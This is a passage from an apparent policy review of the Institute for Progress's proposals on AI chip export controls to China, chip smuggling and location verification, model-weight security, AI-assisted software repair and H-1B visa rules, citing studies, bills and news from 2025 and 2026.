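The 31 to 1 figure is very sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production because that production is so small. In the middle case of *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a separate estimate McGuire made for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, Huawei makes 1 million AI chips in 2026. At IFP's rate of five Huawei chips to one B300, that is about 200,000 B300-equivalents, or 300,000 with other Chinese companies included. Putting this into IFP's formula lowers the advantage without exports from 31 to 17.

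But McGuire also expected more from Nvidia. The paper treats 3 million H200 chips as about 9% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, which implies a total of 8.8 million B300-equivalents, twice IFP's estimate. With both changes, the advantage is about 35 to 1. McGuire's most aggressive case, with 2 million Huawei chips, would reduce it to around 17 to 1. IFP's exact figure is therefore very uncertain, but its conclusion that China would be far behind without US chips does not depend on that figure.

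Chinese factories also produce many defective chips. Only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI processors reportedly worked, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors, or 170 to 180 times after allowing for defects. These numbers support the production forecasts but are not direct inputs to the model. If China solved its defect problem, its output of processors could rise several times over.

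A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would then limit China's chip production. The memory China was expected to produce in 2026 was enough for 275,000 of Huawei's best chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. IFP's figure of 167,000 is three times that, so it depends on Chinese companies having stockpiled enough foreign memory to make up the difference. Every Huawei AI chip that had been publicly taken apart contained Korean memory and a processor made by TSMC. IFP may have overestimated China's memory supply.

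The estimates of Chinese demand are weaker. The 26% figure predates the controls, and the 45% figure comes from a different industry, chipmaking equipment, which Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024. Both estimates depend on Beijing letting its companies buy the chips. IFP knew that China was blocking less powerful Nvidia chips but expected this to be brief, either because Huawei would run out of chips or because Beijing was bargaining for better ones.

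Events in 2026 have not confirmed this so far. By April 2026, China had received none of the H200s that Trump approved in December 2025, according to Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Feith, a former White House official, thought Chinese resistance might explain this as much as American license terms did. Beijing may have been waiting for Blackwells, in which case it would have bought the B30A more eagerly.

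Feith also cited a newer estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. That is about 174,000 B300-equivalents over several years, whereas IFP had assumed 276,000 for 2026 alone. The newer estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so it doesn't show that IFP's 4% was too high. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies use through data centers abroad.

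The 2026 evidence on production mostly favors IFP. Feith testified that Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind the H100 from 2022, but for quantities he repeated IFP's own forecast. The Chinese company Zhipu has built a capable model entirely on domestic chips, which proves that such chips work but is little evidence of how many China can make.

### The Hopper study

After deciding against the B30A in early November, the administration considered the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. On December 7, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* that these older chips were still good enough for leading AI work. Hopper chips powered 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented AI clusters. The H200 had almost six times the processing power of the H20 and about a third more than Huawei's best chip.

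Hopper and Blackwell chips are hard to compare because they support different levels of precision. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes it faster but less accurate. Hoppers can calculate with no fewer than 8 bits, while Blackwells can use 4, and a B300 runs three times as fast with 4 bits as with 8. In late 2025, however, companies were not yet known to be training leading models with 4-bit calculations.

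IFP therefore gave two estimates of the advantage without exports or smuggling, 21 to 1 for 8-bit work and 49 to 1 if American companies made full use of 4-bit calculation. Both are consistent with the October model, which used the government's measure of performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits. A B300 scores 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits, so counting only 8-bit work cuts the American total by a third and lowers the advantage from 31 to 1 to about 21 to 1. IFP assumed that 70% of US compute could use 4-bit calculation. Tripling the speed of that 70% multiplies the American total by 2.4 and raises the advantage to roughly 49 to 1.

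For H200 sales, Khan and colleagues assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have on B30As but get only 70% as much compute. They capped Chinese subsidies at $15 billion and assumed that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue. With no limit on the quantity sold, the advantage fell to between 1.3 and 4.0 for 8-bit calculations and between 2.1 and 6.7 for 4-bit calculations. This is somewhat better for the United States than B30A sales would have been.

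Using H200s, a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster for about 50% more money. For running models, Nvidia advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200. IFP divided this by 2 for the 4-bit advantage, by 3.5 because the test had used poorly connected H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves Blackwell only 1.7 times better per dollar. The 3.5 adjustment is doubtful, since it relies on a way of connecting H200s that Nvidia no longer appeared to sell. Industry experts told IFP that without it, Blackwells would be 2.5 to 5 times better value for typical work with large models.

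### Whether sales keep China dependent

Supporters of chip sales argue that they would weaken China's own chip industry, because every order that goes to Nvidia deprives Huawei of revenue and of customers who would help it find and fix problems. Brookings argued in August 2025 that the scarcity caused by a ban would push China to invest more in its own chips. It added that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across much of the world, so foreign companies might choose Huawei data centers to go with them if its chips became nearly as good as American ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *Analysts warn US could be handing chip market to China* reported that the technology analyst Rob Enderle called the H20 restriction "a godsend for China" when it took effect.

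IFP first replies that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. Its output depends on equipment, yields and memory, so Nvidia's sales would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes manufacturing as a major obstacle and notes that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia. IFP also replies that Beijing will guarantee Huawei a market whatever Washington does, for example by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. IFP would rather slow Huawei directly, by ending all sales to China of the immersion lithography machines that print advanced chips and by tightening controls on memory.

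The first reply is convincing for the next few years, because taking away some of the factories' customers makes little difference to output if they cannot produce more. The reply is less convincing over a decade, because expected sales affect how many factories companies build, although Beijing pays for much of that construction anyway. Feith told the Senate that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable US export controls. These cases show that China can build an industry without the pressure of a ban, but a ban could still affect how quickly it does so.

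IFP's second reply creates a problem for its model, because the more firmly Beijing protects Huawei, the fewer Nvidia chips China will buy and the less the compute advantage will shrink. IFP answered that Beijing would insist on Huawei's chips first and then allow imports to fill the gap. But China had not taken any H200s by April 2026, which suggests that Beijing was willing to go without them for longer than IFP expected.

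The strongest argument for sales concerns software. Most developers write AI programs with Nvidia's CUDA software, and a Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. Khan and colleagues accept that a complete ban could lead Beijing to send Huawei chips to its most expert labs, which would improve Huawei's software. They reply that Beijing had already pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei, which resulted in a failed training run, and that better software is of little use without enough chips. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* also reported that few people expected American technology ever to become China's standard.

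In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the H200 decision on different grounds. It argued that AI progress had reached a plateau, so a lead in compute no longer justified giving up the Chinese market. AI progress has since sped up, which removes the main support for this argument. The argument that bans encourage Chinese investment does not depend on a plateau and remains unresolved.

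### From the B30A refusal to the H200 approval

IFP published its B30A study five days before Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. On October 29, the day before the meeting, Reuters' *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* (2025) focused on the study. The article described the 4-to-1 result as a median scenario in which China gets "a small amount" of chips, but in the model this is the conservative scenario and involves more than 2 million B30As. CSIS's podcast episode *What Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell Chip to China Would Mean* featured two of the study's authors.

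Trump had planned to raise Huang's request for Blackwell sales with Xi, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials warned against it, according to a Wall Street Journal account in The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China*. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell*, 2025). About a week later, the White House reportedly told other agencies that it would not allow the scaled-down chip (de Sa-Mota, *Trump Trade*, 2025).

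The refusal of the B30A sale agreed with IFP's position but does not show that IFP's study influenced the decision. The timing is consistent with the study's estimates having strengthened the officials who opposed the sale, but no official has credited the study, and Rubio could have seen the sale as a security risk without it. The idea of judging exports by their effect on each country's total compute also predated the study. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told the Commerce Department that policy should maintain an "ever-widening gap in AI compute" between the United States and China, and IFP's study linked to that letter.

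On December 8, the day after the Hopper study came out, Trump went against IFP's position and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the price. Stapp called the decision a "massive own goal" in remarks collected by Quartz. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

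The effect depended largely on how many chips the government would license. The announcement set no number, and the license rule followed in January 2026. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) used IFP's estimates to argue that a couple of hundred thousand H200s would do little harm but that millions could upset the AI race. He expected sales to be small and slow, because the administration had announced huge chip sales to the Gulf states in May and then taken six months to approve 35,000 chips. IFP's October formula supports his distinction between the two quantities, since with elastic supply and no smuggling, 200,000 H200s would lower the advantage from 31 to about 24, while 3 million would lower it to about 5.

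Congress continued to hear IFP's figures after its advice had lost influence in the White House. In June 2026, Feith, who already favored strict controls, used IFP's estimates of American and Chinese chip production to argue for new export laws in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. His testimony shows that IFP supplied numbers for the debate, but does not show whether they changed anyone's vote.

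### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had meanwhile considered a different approach in Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. Banks, a Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding US orders first and barred them from offering foreign buyers better terms, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate passed the amendment in October in a package of noncontroversial amendments.

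Microsoft, a large buyer of AI chips, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The White House AI adviser David Sacks urged senators to drop the bill and warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on US chips, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even chips that posed no security threat. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that it would keep chipmakers from getting fair market prices.

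The bill started from the same concern as IFP, which had said in its April paper that every H20 made for China used capacity that could serve American buyers. A rule that puts American customers first works almost like a ban while they are waiting for chips. Once manufacturers catch up, the rule would allow unlimited sales, and the advantage in IFP's October model would still fall to 4 to 1 or lower. The Senate voted before IFP published that model, so the model can't have shaped the bill's text.

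In early December, congressional negotiators left the act out of the final defense bill. Bloomberg Law reported this in *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), five days before Trump approved the H200. Supporters of stricter controls turned to other bills. By July 2026, the Senate's next defense bill was expected to include three of them, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. One of the three, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. IFP's B30A study had recommended such restrictions as the best way to preserve the American advantage in the long run.

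## Securing chips and AI models, 2025 to 2026

Smugglers can get around limits on sales to China by buying chips in another country, and spies can still copy a model's weights out of an American data center. IFP worked on both problems in 2025 and 2026. It wanted exported chips to show their location, AI companies to protect their models against foreign governments, and AI tools used to repair insecure software.

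### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

IFP takes its smuggling figure from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank. Its median estimate was that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Tim Fist of IFP built the underlying model with Erich Grunewald, so IFP's later assumption that smugglers take 4% of US chips rests partly on its own staff's work.

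The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and records the spread of results. It covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large volumes directly from server makers and send part of the hardware to China. The inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of orders, come from known cases where possible. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

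As a rough check, the authors searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, close to the model's median, but the authors consider the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same chips, and some may have had none. The authors estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

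Later evidence makes CNAS's low estimate for 2024 look too low. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 chips, or five to ten times CNAS's low estimate for the whole year. These are only charges, and the alleged scheme may have lasted more than a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

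### BIS's budget and rewards for informants

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, and it spends about $55 million a year of its budget on enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026. Congress approved a 23% increase, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on a whistleblower bill. That increase, a little over a third of the one the White House wanted, would bring the budget to about $235 million. BIS plans to spend some of the new money on more agents.

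More agents would still need to know where to look. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives the example of Huawei, which used front companies to get more than 2.9 million AI processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The violation was discovered only when an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. CNAS recommended that chip companies check their customers more carefully and notify BIS when a controlled chip changes owners. It also wanted US intelligence agencies to make smuggling a priority.

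Congress has gone furthest with CNAS's proposal to reward informants. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of the fine. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, and IAPS calculates that a $1 billion fine on TSMC over the Huawei chips could have earned an informant $300 million. Informants could stay anonymous and would not have to be American, which matters because most violations happen abroad. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

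Fines, which have had a median of $29 million a year since 2011, would fund the program. But an informant would get nothing if BIS couldn't collect the fine, and many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia with no assets in the United States. IAPS replies that large server builders and distributors do have American operations. This is a good argument for the program, but it also means the rewards would work best against large companies. IAPS warns that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the money on enforcement generally, so it proposes limiting the fund to rewards and the program's core work.

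The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill still had to pass the House, and its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, said he hoped to get it through, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026).

### Conditional export controls

By early 2025, BIS's efforts to stop smuggling had left only 18 countries free of restrictions on AI chips. IFP's Tao Burga proposed an alternative in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), a chapter of the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook that IFP published with three partners. BIS would set stricter limits on chips that are easy to smuggle than on chips with built-in security features, which would give chip companies a commercial reason to develop those features.

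The proposal turns IFP's earlier suggestion for the AI Action Plan into draft rule text. Burga would lower each company's yearly limit on license-free imports from 1,700 chips, worth about $42.5 million, to 200 in less trusted countries and suspected smuggling centers, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. A smuggler who wanted 100,000 chips would then need 500 shell companies instead of about 60. Chips that BIS had certified as "High Security" would keep the limit of 1,700.

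To get the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show either that BIS could regularly check, for example every month, that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country, or that the chip would become much less useful for activities such as training advanced models if it were moved to one. In both cases, tampering would have to be expensive or leave evidence. BIS would certify each chip model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the protection works, for example by paying outside experts to attack it. Sales to China and Russia would not qualify, because their governments could probably defeat the protection.

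There was some precedent. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the major cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard. BIS had also begun requiring one group of data center operators to verify that their chips stay in the approved country.

Burga's design has little security risk because it only tightens the rules. If no company applied for a certificate, the lower limit would apply. But the reward is also modest, because a certified chip would only regain the access that every chip already had. Burga left open the possibility of a higher limit for certified chips. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would rescind the rule containing the 1,700-chip exemption, which left the draft text with no rule to amend.

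The incentive may be emerging anyway. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All but Brazil were on Burga's list. A US reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped get sales approved.

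### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The easiest security feature to add is a location check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that should be in Malaysia, and the reply arrives 5 milliseconds later. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometers and the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

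A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. An honest owner may fail the check as a result, but a smuggler can't pass it from China just by manipulating the network. The chip also signs each reply with a secret key, so a different computer near the server can't answer for it. A smuggler could try to extract the key, but Burga argues that doing this for thousands of chips, and forging replies with the right timing, may be feasible only for state-backed groups with physical access to the chips.

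Disconnecting a chip is much easier. A chip that stops responding might be broken or switched off, so BIS can't treat this as proof of smuggling, but it can use it to decide which chips to investigate. The check would be less useful if many honest owners kept their chips offline. It can only place a chip within an area tens to hundreds of miles across. It doesn't show what work the chip is doing, so it can't detect a Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet.

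The method works on existing hardware. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also uses signal delay to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

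### Hardware that could verify more than location

In August 2025 Ammann and Dalrymple proposed much more ambitious hardware in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*. A company that wants to show that its model passed a safety test currently has to give an outside auditor access to the model or ask people to take its word. Even with access, the auditor can't be sure the company didn't change the model afterward. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had been driven.

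The proposal would add a second, smaller "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and connect it to the path data takes in and out. It could confirm that a particular model had passed a test, or measure how much compute went into training it. The authors hope it could eventually also show that a developer had included certain safeguards, or had left out data useful for making biological weapons. The processor would send out a signed answer, while the weights and training data stayed encrypted or on site. Software can in principle do the same with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but these still require far too much computation for AI.

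A sealed enclosure would protect both processors. If someone opened it, the system would erase its secrets and disable the chip. The same technology would make weights harder to steal, because a thief who copied the encrypted files could not use them without a key held in the hardware.

None of this exists as a finished product. The proposal was for a three-year program costing about $30 million, run either in the style of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) or by a focused research organization (a nonprofit set up to solve one technical problem by a deadline). The program would build a prototype and test it under realistic conditions, then leave production to industry. Even if it had started immediately, it would have ended in August 2028. The proposal's case for urgency is that companies will install most future AI hardware over the next few years, but on that schedule many of those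 chips would not have the new protection. The idea has since reappeared in a proposal for a verification consortium.

The hardware could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size without a valid license. This use is somewhat at odds with IFP's foreword to the collection, which accepts common criticisms of such licensing as brittle and top-down. An earlier copy of the paper, also on IFP's site, included a note that Ammann and Dalrymple were writing in a personal capacity, so IFP doesn't necessarily support every use they describe.

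### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips, according to Legis1. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 gives Commerce a year to require security mechanisms that reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.

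The Chip Security Act would allow several ways of keeping track of chips and would not require electronic tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists site inspections, a US company's certification that it still controls all the chips, signal-delay measurements by a trusted server, and any other method Commerce approves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, exporters would have to report suspected smuggling, and Commerce would study further measures. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware.

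This flexibility could weaken the law. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. Commerce could fix this without a new law by requiring inspections at short notice or by choosing signal delay.

Burga had warned that requiring security features on every exported chip could force companies to use technology that wasn't ready, but made an exception for delay-based checks. The bill is therefore close to IFP's position, although it replaces the reward for secure chips with a mandate. The bill's reference to signals from a trusted "landmark" server is distinctive, but IAPS had published a study of location verification in 2024, before IFP's playbook or the bill, so the similarity is weak evidence that IFP influenced the text.

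Thirty lawmakers, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats, backed the House version. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly sending Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case made the bill seem more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That June, companies that sell tracking technology and would profit from the bill supported it in a letter.

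By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on December 3. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The measures could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act had been from the previous year's defense bill at a similar stage.

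### Back doors, cost and lost sales

Nvidia's slogan on chip security is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor gives an outsider hidden access to a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A delay check also needs only a short signed reply, which gives the server no control over the chip.

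This is a good defense of the bill, but not of the more ambitious proposals in IFP's publications. Ammann and Dalrymple's enclosure would disable a chip after tampering, and Burga suggested revoking the operating license of a chip that had moved to a forbidden country. A foreign customer might reasonably fear that more requirements will follow location checks, especially since the bill orders a study of further measures. Added software can also have flaws. According to CSIS, the draft would make Commerce responsible for ensuring that the mechanisms don't create weaknesses hackers could use.

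The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

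Nvidia's own actions are better evidence against the claim that tracking is infeasible or too expensive, at least for software checks on recent chips. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require smaller, AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, to help prevent smuggling. Martin reports that the software is free and was already monitoring more than 100,000 chips. But that is a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold, and on-site inspections would cost more.

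Sales are harder to predict. The reseller with customers in Malaysia worried that extra checks would delay orders from honest buyers, and some buyers may prefer chips that no American company can track. Supporters expect sales to grow, arguing that BIS could safely approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if it knew that the chips would stay there. But a tracking requirement doesn't itself loosen any limit, so that growth depends on what BIS does next. Burga's proposal put the check and the reward in the same rule, which would have given exporters more certainty.

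In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep chip rules out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Beijing denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### The Launch Sequence

Ammann and Dalrymple's paper is part of The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposed projects that IFP published in August 2025. IFP first described the projects as ways to "accelerate AI for science and security" and later as ways to "prepare the world for advanced AI". It called for more proposals in 2026.

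In the foreword, IFP argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters as much as which ones arrive. AI that can break into computers can also find and repair their weaknesses, so much depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first. Companies have little commercial reason to build some defenses because the benefits go to everyone. IFP estimated that research on AI misuse and misalignment made up only about 2% of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year. It considered export controls useful for slowing China but wrote that they "can't maintain our advantage forever", so the United States should use the time gained to build defenses.

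In cybersecurity, IFP thinks that faster defensive work may be enough, because defenders can quickly use the same AI as attackers. This assumes that defenders can install fixes for software flaws about as fast as attackers can exploit them. In parts of biology, IFP also wants to restrict dangerous capabilities, because a pandemic could spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines or install air-cleaning lamps.

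### Security Level 5

The most demanding security goal in the collection is Security Level 5, the top of the scale in RAND's 2024 report. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. These governments can spend years on one target, and they can recruit an employee, plant equipment in the supply chain or use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

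AI companies find this level hard to reach because their models are in constant use. A company can't disconnect a model that has to answer customers over the internet. Researchers also want to change the models quickly, and strict isolation and access rules slow them down, which is a drawback for a company racing its competitors.

One defense relies on the size of the weights. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and its answers leave the data center through a link that physically can't carry more than 1 megabyte per second. A thief who used the entire link would need more than 11 days to copy the model, and customers would notice that the service had stopped. Using only 1% of the link would take over three years. The defense fails if someone can carry out a storage device, compress the weights greatly or install a second connection, so Level 5 also requires physical security, trustworthy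 hardware and close control of staff.

Level 5 is the project with the most visible group of people working on it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI data centers to be able to resist attacks from foreign states by 2028 or 2029. It leads a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Security executives from the industry advise the task force. It has held workshops and is writing a standard that accounts for competitive pressure and the need for speed.

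The task force started five months before The Launch Sequence came out, so the collection can't have created it, though IFP may have brought it attention. The task force's membership makes it more likely that companies will be able to follow the standard, but the task force can't require them to. This leaves unsolved the competition problem that IFP raised in its case for Special Compute Zones. The target date also leaves today's models exposed for another two or three years.

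### Rewriting and repairing insecure software

Another project in the collection, The Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code. Much of this code is in C and C++, older languages that let a faulty program read or write outside the memory it should be using. Attackers can exploit such errors to steal data or take control of a computer. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors because its compiler rejects unsafe code before the program can run. Translating old programs by hand is slow, but AI can do much of the translation and then test whether the old and new versions behave the same way.

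Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the new version is correct, and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects still have to understand and accept it. IFP also expected slow federal purchasing rules to delay the automated rewriting of software in critical infrastructure, and wanted officials to fix those rules before the technology was ready. It made a similar point about formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such proofs were extremely expensive in 2025, but IFP thought better AI could suddenly make them affordable.

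Operation Patchlight, the project for AI-assisted cyber defense, would help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. DARPA was already working on both problems before IFP published its proposals. It had started a program in 2024 to translate C into Rust automatically, and it ran a competition for AI systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. The hardware paper still includes an appeal for people to build the projects.

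Both projects become more urgent as AI gets better at finding flaws. IFP warned that attackers could run coding agents around the clock to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and that defenses might not improve as fast.

A tool that only found flaws would leave maintainers with a growing backlog of repairs. Tested patches would reduce the backlog if maintainers had time to review them. A successful rewrite in Rust would remove many memory errors at once, including ones nobody has found yet.

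## Visa fees and wage rules, September 2025 to October 2026

The Trump administration left immigration out of its AI Action Plan, and in September 2025 it began making the H-1B visa more expensive and harder to get. IFP agreed with officials that a lottery was a poor way to choose skilled workers, but disagreed with most of what they replaced it with.

### How the lottery worked

The law allows 85,000 new H-1B visas a year for most employers, including 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap. For fiscal 2026, employers entered 343,981 registrations. USCIS drew names at random, first from everyone and then from the remaining holders of advanced US degrees. It had to select about 120,000 to fill the 85,000 places, because many selections never lead to an approved petition. A company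 trying to hire an AI researcher therefore had about a one in three chance, the same as a company filling a routine job.

The lottery also favored companies that entered many workers. Large IT outsourcing firms, which supply staff to other companies, could register thousands of workers and use whoever was selected. In January 2025, Jeremy Neufeld of IFP proposed ranking workers by pay instead, with adjustments for age and region so that young workers and those in cheaper cities would not automatically lose.

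### The $100,000 payment of September 2025

On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. The proclamation relied on the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners, according to *DHS Proposes New $103,265 H-1B Fee*, a law firm's comparison. A month later, the government clarified that many workers already in the country were exempt (O'Quinn and Steevens, 2025, *USCIS Issues New Guidance on Presidential Proclamation Imposing $100,000 Fee*), so a company hiring a foreign student straight from an American university usually didn't have to pay the fee.

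Within days, IFP identified a way to avoid the payment. A multinational company could bring in staff on L visas, which are for transfers between a company's own offices, and then switch them to H-1Bs, but a startup with no foreign office could not.

The payment still deterred most employers. Petitions for workers abroad fell by 91%, and the drop grew from 81% in the first full month to over 97% in the last. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) predicted a weaker response, estimating that employers would pay for 30% to 56% of the affected registrations. It also found that only 11.5% of the affected workers had a master's degree or higher, compared with 63.8% of exempt workers. Most of the US-trained graduates whom IFP most wanted to keep were therefore exempt.

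A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa payment as an unlawful tax on June 8, 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). In July an appeals court refused to restore it during the appeal because the government had not shown it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). Trump extended the requirement for another year in September (Jacob, 2026, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*). A second judge then blocked it because of how the government had made the rule, according to Ramesh (2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). No later ruling had revived it by early December 2026.

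### Selection by wage level

Five days after the proclamation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a regulation that would weight the lottery rather than abolish it. The regulation needed no new law and included no fee for employers. DHS published the final version on December 29, 2025, and first used it in March 2026.

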